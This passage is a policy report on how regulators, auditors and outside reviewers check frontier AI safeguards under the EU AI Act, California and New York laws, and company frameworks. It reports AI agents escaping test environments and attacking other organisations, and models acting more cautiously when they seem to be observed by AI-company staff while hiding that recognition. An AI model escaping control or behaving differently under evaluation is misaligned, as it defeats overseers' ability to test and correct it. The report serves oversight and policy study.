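A company that sells a CV sorter therefore assesses its own compliance. The people who judged the sorter's remaining bias acceptable may also certify that their judgment was correct. The EU accepts this partly because there are far more such systems than qualified outside assessors, and partly because it has long trusted manufacturers to assess many ordinary products themselves.

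National market surveillance authorities carry out the outside check later. They can demand the technical documentation, the data a provider used for training and testing, and in some cases the source code. They can also re-examine a system that its provider classed as exempt. If they find a breach, they can order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market. Fines for most breaches go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

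Under Article 82 of the Act, if these authorities find that a system meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must require the company to remove the danger. Suppose the hospital software for sorting emergency patients passed its assessment, but nurses later found that it misread scans from a new type of machine. The authority could act without first proving that the provider had broken a rule.

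None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The European standards were late, and providers would have had little to assess themselves against without them. The delay also has a lasting effect, because the rules mostly exempt systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. A CV sorter that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays the same could remain exempt for years if only private employers use it.

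### General-purpose models in the EU

The European Commission checks general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, alone or with outside experts. It can then require the developer to comply, to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

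The Commission can demand safeguards when its own evaluation raises a serious concern about systemic risk, even if the developer has followed its framework perfectly. This is the clearest power in any of the four sets of rules to judge whether safeguards are adequate. If the developer signed the code of practice, officials can start with the Model Report, which contains the developer's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, and test the weakest step in that reasoning.

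The first big test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and attacked other organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected anyone based in the EU. As of 6 December it had opened no formal investigation, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter expected proceedings to open in December or January.

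The companies may have a strong defence because Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both breaches happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing whether the Act applied when the inquiry became public. The people who spoke about the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

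The Act's text partly supports each side. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from development, as well as from release and use. The duty to address development risks would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The Commission's case is probably strongest for any model that was already on sale when it escaped, since the duties clearly applied to that model by then.

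If the companies win, the most powerful of these laws will have a large gap, because the Commission won't be able to ask about a model's safeguards until the model is on the market. A developer could run a dangerous model internally for months before then.

### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. AGORA's copy of the statute lists ten topics for the framework, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. For each topic, the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" it, so a framework with very high thresholds meets this requirement as well as one with low thresholds.

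The developer is then legally bound by what it wrote. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law permits a mistaken statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains.

Holding companies to their own promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. A developer that promises monitors that catch 99% of attacks breaks its framework if they catch 97%, while one that promises "appropriate monitoring" could catch 60% and be hard to fault. A developer can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Publication gives some protection because journalists, customers and other governments will read the justification, but nobody in the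 state government has to agree with it.

The state learns about problems mainly from the companies. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

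The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might therefore go unreported.

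Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers, who may well be the state's best source of information, but they can report only what they happen to see.

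SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General make rules under the new law. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends changes to key definitions, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

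New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles California's SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. Its main additions are a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a register that developers can already join. An earlier version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court judge whether safeguards were adequate. The governor and legislature removed that ban from the final law. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

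A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million, which is very little for these companies. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $60 million by skipping a three-week test that its framework requires. If it thinks only about money, a fine deters it when

chance of the fine × size of the fine > gain from skipping the test

With a state fine of $1 million, a developer profits from skipping the test even if it is certain to get caught. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.2 billion, so a 5% chance of paying it in full would cancel the gain. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and developers have other reasons to keep their promises, such as the risk of lawsuits or losing customers. Still, the state fines mainly serve to establish publicly that a company broke its promises.

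### The case for "trust but verify"

The best defence of California's approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what supports it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

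This makes sense as a first step. The first versions of company frameworks contained rules that the companies later found unworkable, and a legislature would have taken much longer to fix them than Anthropic did. Public frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, and these comparisons may show which safeguards are worth making compulsory.

The trust part of the arrangement is much more developed than the verification part. Singer and colleagues write that the approach empowers government to verify claims, but SB 53 gives no official a right to test a model or routinely inspect a company. The state depends heavily on summaries written by the companies to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare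 for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow too fast for yearly reviews to track.

The people who carry out the law must make some basic choices, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Sorting is difficult because members of the public can submit reports too. Suppose the Office of Emergency Services receives 1,000 reports in a year, of which ten describe serious incidents. A quick screening flags nine of the ten, but also 5% of the other 990. Staff then have about 59 cases to investigate, of which only nine are serious. A small office could spend most of its year on the other 50, and it would not investigate the serious incident that the screening missed.

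Outsiders won't be able to check this work closely. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summaries that begin in January 2027 will be anonymous and aggregated. Secrecy may encourage companies to report more candidly, but much of the evidence the law produces will go only to a few officials.

Companies write their own frameworks, so better verification would show whether each company applied its own scale honestly, but not whether one company's "High" means the same as another's.

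### Who should define the levels?

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November whose text names no sponsor, would replace the companies' scales with an official one. The standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

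Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. While a company is still building a model, they would test whether its safeguards match its risk. They would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. This arrangement is based on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and on the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in its contractors' factories. Under a separate part of the proposal, companies that supply AI for high-risk military work and knowingly conceal serious risks could face civil liability.

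The main argument for official levels is that a company shouldn't decide how much danger other people must accept from its product, because it receives the revenue from an early release while most of the harm from a mistake would fall on strangers. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, called on Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards (ARI, 2026).

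Official levels would also let examiners hold every company to the same requirements, so a developer with strict safeguards wouldn't lose customers to a laxer one. Courts would have a standard for deciding whether a developer had been careless. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a definition of acceptable risk first among ten gaps in the country's rules. The list also includes the lack of legal powers to access models or stop them. Even an inspector with full access would need a definition of acceptable risk to judge what they found.

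The opposing argument is that companies know more about their models than regulators do. They see the models months before anyone else, and they know which tests a model has learned to recognise and which safeguards failed last week. A government scale could easily be out of date when it appears. Anthropic couldn't define safeguards several levels ahead, and agencies with less information would probably do worse. Anthropic acknowledges in its June 2026 policy framework that the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "is young". A wrong official list could also do more damage than a wrong company list, because every developer would have to follow it.

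The comparison with nuclear facilities is weaker than the proposal suggests. The Department of Energy categorises a facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. AI has no equally good measure, since training compute and capability tests are both imperfect guides to risk. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues in *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing systems.

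Some critics worry more that rules will be too strict. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) writes that members of the incoming Congress want heavy-handed rules. Because any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers lighter rules, he sees a chance for a law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

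Regulators' lack of staff is a serious objection to embedded examiners, though money is only a small part of the problem. Placing 15 examiners at each of twelve frontier developers would take 180 people. At $500,000 a year per examiner, including equipment and offices, that would cost $90 million a year, a modest sum beside what the developers spend. It would be much harder to find 180 people who can judge the security of a frontier model and would rather work for the government than for a developer. The contributor notes in *Trust but Verify* show how small the field is. Since completing their work on the paper, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

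Examiners who work inside a company can also miss things or grow too sympathetic to it. Dozens of federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan in 2012, when one of its trading groups lost about $6 billion. Access gives a regulator much better information, but examiners still have to notice the important facts and be willing to report them.

The large developers are now proposing stricter rules than the present ones. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability, with independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion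 of damage. These figures are almost exactly those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but under the draft they would be grounds for stopping a release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further than either state law by proposing compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on industry practice when setting the standards, but to keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions.

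Companies may have mixed motives for supporting these proposals. Federal rules could replace stricter state ones, and a standard based on existing practice suits the companies that already follow it. But several of the proposals would take decisions away from the companies that support them.

Congress has at least three serious AI bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Both would leave testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is closest to the November proposal. It would place government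 evaluators inside companies and hold models to government standards, and it could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

Senators have discussed judging adequacy without official levels. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty adapts more easily than a list, but "reasonable" would mean little until officials or courts had decided some cases, and the first case could involve a catastrophe.

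Much of the dispute comes from treating a hazard level as one decision when it involves two. How much risk the public should bear is a value judgement, and an elected government has a far better claim to make it than a company does. Choosing safeguards that keep a particular model below that limit is an engineering problem, and the developer usually knows most about it. A government could set the limit and a short list of minimum measures, let the developer choose the rest, and send examiners to test the result. The November proposal gives developers less choice because it requires a set of safeguards at each level. This approach suits protection against theft better than defences against jailbreaks.

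Any of these schemes also needs interim measures for the period before it takes effect. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until the standards exist, an official using those powers would have to judge what is too dangerous largely from the developer's own levels and test results.

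## How auditors judge safeguards and what outside reviews found

An official who has to judge a model from its developer's own levels and test results would want an independent auditor to check them first. Auditors usually can't order a company to change anything, so an audit's usefulness depends on what the company lets the auditor see and say.

The glossary of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, lists three things an audit may assess: whether the company followed its framework, whether its safeguards work, and whether it identified and evaluated its risks correctly. A company can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

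### Four checks in order

To find out whether safeguards match a risk, an auditor can work through four questions:

| Question | Evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk level right? | Test results, incident records and the reasoning behind the estimate | The model without its filters and refusals, and enough computing power to repeat tests |
| Would the safeguards be enough for that level if they worked as designed? | Design documents and the acceptance criterion | The engineers who designed them |
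| Do the safeguards work in operation? | Fresh test results and logs | The live system, without advance notice |
| Do the records match what staff do? | The risk register, the history of changes and lists of who can open which systems | Staff at every level |

Auditors check the risk level first because the later checks depend on it. Suppose a developer gives a model one try at each of 100 hacking tasks. The model completes 12, fewer than the 20 that would require stronger safeguards. An auditor then allows ten tries per task and better tools, and the model completes 35. The existing safeguards may work perfectly, but the developer chose them for a less capable model. The auditor doesn't have to repeat every test, but ten tries at a task take about ten times as much computing power as one.

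An auditor can answer the second question largely on paper. In the example of the 20 criminal groups, the damage would be €100 million a year without safeguards, so a developer with a limit of €20 million can let at most 20% of the groups through. Suppose the engineers assume that vetting stops 60% of the groups and that filters stop 60% of the rest. Then 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, get through, and the design passes. But the groups that fool the vetting staff are probably the more skilled ones. If the filters stop only 40% of those, 24% of all the groups get through and the damage is €24 million, which is above the limit. An auditor could find this weakness by asking the engineers how they arrived at the second 60%.

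To answer the third question, the auditor has to test the safeguard itself. According to the online shop's register, its filter stopped 900 of 1,000 staged leaks in February. If an auditor stages 200 new leaks, the filter should stop about 180. If the filter still worked as well as it did in February, fewer than one in 10,000 such tests would find it stopping 160 or fewer leaks, so a result that low means something has changed.

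A single test can't show that a safeguard worked all year. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers had had an eleven-month gap that it hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document. The company then took a worse view of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still no worse than "low". A test on one random day of that year would have had an 11 in 12 chance of falling within the gap, provided that it covered the affected requests. Shorter failures are harder to catch. With 12 random test days in a year, the chance that at least one falls within a one-month failure is

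1 − (11/12)^12 ≈ 65%

Testing on the first of every month would catch such a failure for certain, but staff would know when to expect the auditor.

The last check compares records with practice. An auditor who picks 59 entries at random from a long register and finds no mismatch can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the entries are wrong. But to recognise a mismatch, the auditor has to talk to the people who do the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. An engineer can explain in a minute that the team replaced the filter in June, a change the auditor might never find in the files.

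It also makes sense to look at a few records early. If staff have changed a system since they wrote its design documents, the second check can't be based on those documents.

### Procedure and substance

Anthropic's policy provides for a procedural audit and a substantive review. About once a year, Anthropic has a third party check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits the audit to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

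A procedural reviewer could check that Risk Reports came out every three to six months, that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved them, and that at least 200 employees received the full version. The reviewer would need only dates, signatures and distribution lists, so the review would take fairly little work and two reviewers would seldom disagree. But the reviewer would have no grounds to object if a report met these requirements and wrongly concluded that a model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon.

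External reviewers assess the substance of a Risk Report, judging whether it contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, which key claims are doubtful, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. Each section goes to at least one reviewer, with no redactions except those required by law or needed to protect Anthropic's legal rights. Reviewers also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether any of them bears on a point where they disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

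Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an external review of any Risk Report since April 2026, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. But a review that the Trust requests can be private.

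The second condition usefully gives Anthropic a reason to redact less. It also seems to be based on the assumption that readers can check an unredacted report. Readers of the full text can follow the argument, but they can't repeat the tests, question staff or inspect the live system, so they can do little to answer the third and fourth questions. For a highly capable model, it would be better to require an external review whether or not the report is redacted.

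Anthropic has brought in an outside reviewer for both of its Risk Reports so far. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reviewed the sections on automated AI research. For the February report, METR's evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to the organisation's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated one, which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. For the August report, METR saw a private version and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk was low but questions whether its models were still below an early-warning threshold, which a procedural review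 would not have done.

### Scoring twelve published frameworks

Few outsiders get this much access, so most assessments rely on what companies publish. The most detailed, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers the twelve companies that had published a safety framework after promising to at the Seoul summit. It leaves out six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had made the same promise but had not published one, and these may be the weakest cases.

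The researchers used 65 criteria based on the risk-management framework of Campos and colleagues, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on a criterion. 0% means the company's framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means an exemplary approach. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones.

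One researcher gave the first scores for governance and another gave the rest, then two more checked them for consistency. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published their reasons, suggestions for improvement and, where available, a quotation.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
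| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
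| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copies the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so the low scores are partly a matter of choice. It would reach 75% on governance, probably because companies can borrow risk committees and auditors from banking or aviation. It would reach only 39% on analysis and evaluation, where the researchers suggest that good methods may not exist yet.

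Small differences in the table mean little. With 65 criteria, raising the score on one criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to the overall score, so three such changes could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The ranking also depends on the weights, and OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29% if governance didn't count.

Seven of the twelve companies (OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere) scored 0% on internal audit, meaning checks by staff independent of the people who manage the risks. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, but its framework doesn't make clear whether its internal auditors would examine AI risks and safeguards or only compliance with procedures. External audit was somewhat more common. G42 scored 90% for promising yearly external audits of compliance, and Anthropic scored 75% for its yearly procedural review. All twelve companies scored 0% on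 promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

The second of the four checks is also hard to carry out from these documents, because they give an auditor little to measure safeguards against. No company scored above 10% on setting a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. No company scored above 50% on showing that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk within what it tolerates.

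### What discretionary wording does

Many of the frameworks say the company "may consider" an important step, or will take it "as appropriate". xAI's framework said the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". A regulator can't show that a company broke such a promise, because doing nothing is consistent with it. This matters more now that California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks.

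xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records how some of the wording became looser. In February 2025, xAI committed itself to having outside teams test its safeguards. In August it said only that it might give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no figure. An auditor could at least try to check whether progress had doubled, but two auditors could easily disagree about what is substantial.

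Companies can reasonably argue for flexibility, because nobody knows exactly which safeguards a future model will need. The researchers accept that loose wording can suit a framework meant to help a company learn. It works much less well if regulators are supposed to enforce the framework. A company can keep some flexibility by making a firm promise about the result and leaving the method open. For example, if a developer promises that "outside testers will get past our safeguards in fewer than 5% of attempts," an auditor can check that figure and the developer can still choose which filters to use.

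### What the scores can't show

The researchers scored companies' written frameworks rather than their practices. A developer with good internal practices gets a low score if its framework is short, and a developer with a well-written framework gets a high score even if it ignores it. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. A score of zero for internal audit means only that the framework doesn't mention it, so the company may still have internal auditors.

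The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A developer can earn points for a clear capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. An auditor can therefore answer almost none of the four audit questions from these scores, but can use them to see whether a company has promised enough for an audit to start.

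SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this, and their published reasons let others check for favouritism. Three of the researchers also helped to write the framework that supplied the criteria, so companies that manage risk in other ways may look worse than they are.

Some of the scores are already out of date. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since been replaced by version 3.4. The new version would probably lose points because it drops the earlier commitment to pause, for which Anthropic scored 50%. But it should gain some for promising that external reviewers can publish freely, a criterion on which all twelve companies scored zero. Google DeepMind has also updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, and in August 2026 OpenAI was planning to rewrite its own.

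### GovAI on Anthropic's new policy

Two GovAI researchers, writing in their own names, assessed the third version of Anthropic's policy soon after it appeared. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They thought a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took a risk seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They don't expect the same effect from a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.

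They became more positive as they studied the details. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. Risk Reports weaken that incentive. They also cover internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed, which no other frontier developer was doing in a structured way. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards.

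GovAI's researchers remain most doubtful about verification. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must arrange an independent review only under narrow conditions. For now, they write, the company "will effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic says in its policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. The researchers think Anthropic could help create them, for instance by promising to work with any that appear. They also suggest easy commitments that an outsider could verify, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

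The Trust gained new powers over external reviews about six weeks after GovAI last updated this assessment. These powers partly address the assessment, because someone other than Anthropic's management can now request a review and reject an unsuitable reviewer. However, the Trust is still part of Anthropic's own governance, and no outside regulator can use these powers.

### New demand for auditors

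Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The delay leaves time to train auditors and agree on methods, but developers will presumably release several generations of models in the meantime. How much the audits achieve will depend on which of the four questions they cover.

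The White House has obtained promises that take effect sooner but that nobody can enforce. On 30 September 2026, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December, after meeting the government's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

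| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team that monitors model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | To hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

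This would be a real change for some of these companies. In SaferAI's study, none of the six scored above 25% on internal audit, and three scored zero.

The promises have large gaps. The auditors have no deadline, so a company can keep its promise by signing a contract in December and receiving the first report years later. Each company will also hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have no standards to apply. Each company writes its own standards, so six auditors could approve six very different levels of safety. Amazon and Microsoft, which have also published frameworks, are not among the signatories.

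The White House published the promises four weeks before the first deadline. A company can sign a contract in that time, but it has little time to compare auditors, check them for conflicts of interest and negotiate what the chosen auditor may see and publish. A company in a hurry could easily end up with a procedural audit, because more firms know how to do one.

### Who pays, and who decides what the public reads

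An auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting a company that chooses and pays it. The problem is worse for frontier AI than for ordinary accounting because there are so few clients. If a specialist firm audits six developers for equal fees, it loses a sixth of its income when one leaves. A big accounting firm would lose a much smaller share, but it probably has few people who can judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills was done well.

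Anthropic's policy bars a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who carry out the review, and their superiors, must also have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there. The policy advises against using teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic "and similar companies". A firm that only audited frontier developers would fail that test, even though it might have the most experience. If a regulator charged developers a fee and chose the auditor itself, the auditor would have less reason to please the developer, though it might want to please the regulator instead.

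Working closely with a company can compromise an auditor, just as money can. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo expects evaluators to make friends with staff and then find it hard to criticise them. But Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, so they can't be kept out of the companies. Rotating them between companies every year or so would help, though some of the knowledge they had built up would be lost.

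Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how a similar arrangement works. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors speed up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

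That is much better than silent editing, because readers know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. But they still can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. A second auditor with the same access could reduce the reliance on METR, especially if the two worked separately and published their conclusions before comparing them.

### No agreed standard, and models that notice tests

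Krywko reports that AI auditors have no common standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Financial auditors can disagree about a company's accounts, but they apply the same accounting rules. Even assessments of AI companies' public documents give very different results. SaferAI's researchers gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The results differ because SaferAI's researchers scored only written commitments, while AI Lab Watch also considered evidence such as published safety research. Either choice is defensible, but a company that could pick its own auditor could choose the one whose method gave it a higher score.

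Models can also behave differently for an auditor than for the public. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

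Chiodo's answer is to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it's being observed. This would help with the third of the four checks, because an auditor who reads a random selection of real conversations sees how the safeguards work under normal conditions. Steinhardt objects that such sampling can't reveal new problems before they happen. It can also easily miss rare problems. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, an auditor who reads 10,000 of them has only about a 1% chance of seeing one. Auditors therefore need staged tests to look for rare dangers, and they need real conversations to check that those tests are realistic.

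Outside reviews can also be slow. METR's review of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 appeared on 5 November, almost four months later, though it was part of an unusually deep investigation. By the time the public reads about a model, the developer may have replaced or changed it. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role's work, and few such experts are available.

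A yearly audit, as in Illinois, suits parts of the work that change slowly, such as how a company keeps records and who can overrule a safety decision. Auditors need to recheck the risk level and the design of the safeguards whenever a model becomes much more capable. Developers could speed this up by giving auditors permanent access to a test system, so they can repeat earlier tests on the current model without negotiating a new contract.

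## What happened when models crossed company thresholds in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had to apply one of their most serious thresholds. OpenAI decided on 1 September that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Both companies had written rules in advance and published accounts of what they did, so outsiders can at least try to check whether the safeguards came in time and whether the companies changed the thresholds as the models approached them.

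### OpenAI's rule before Astra

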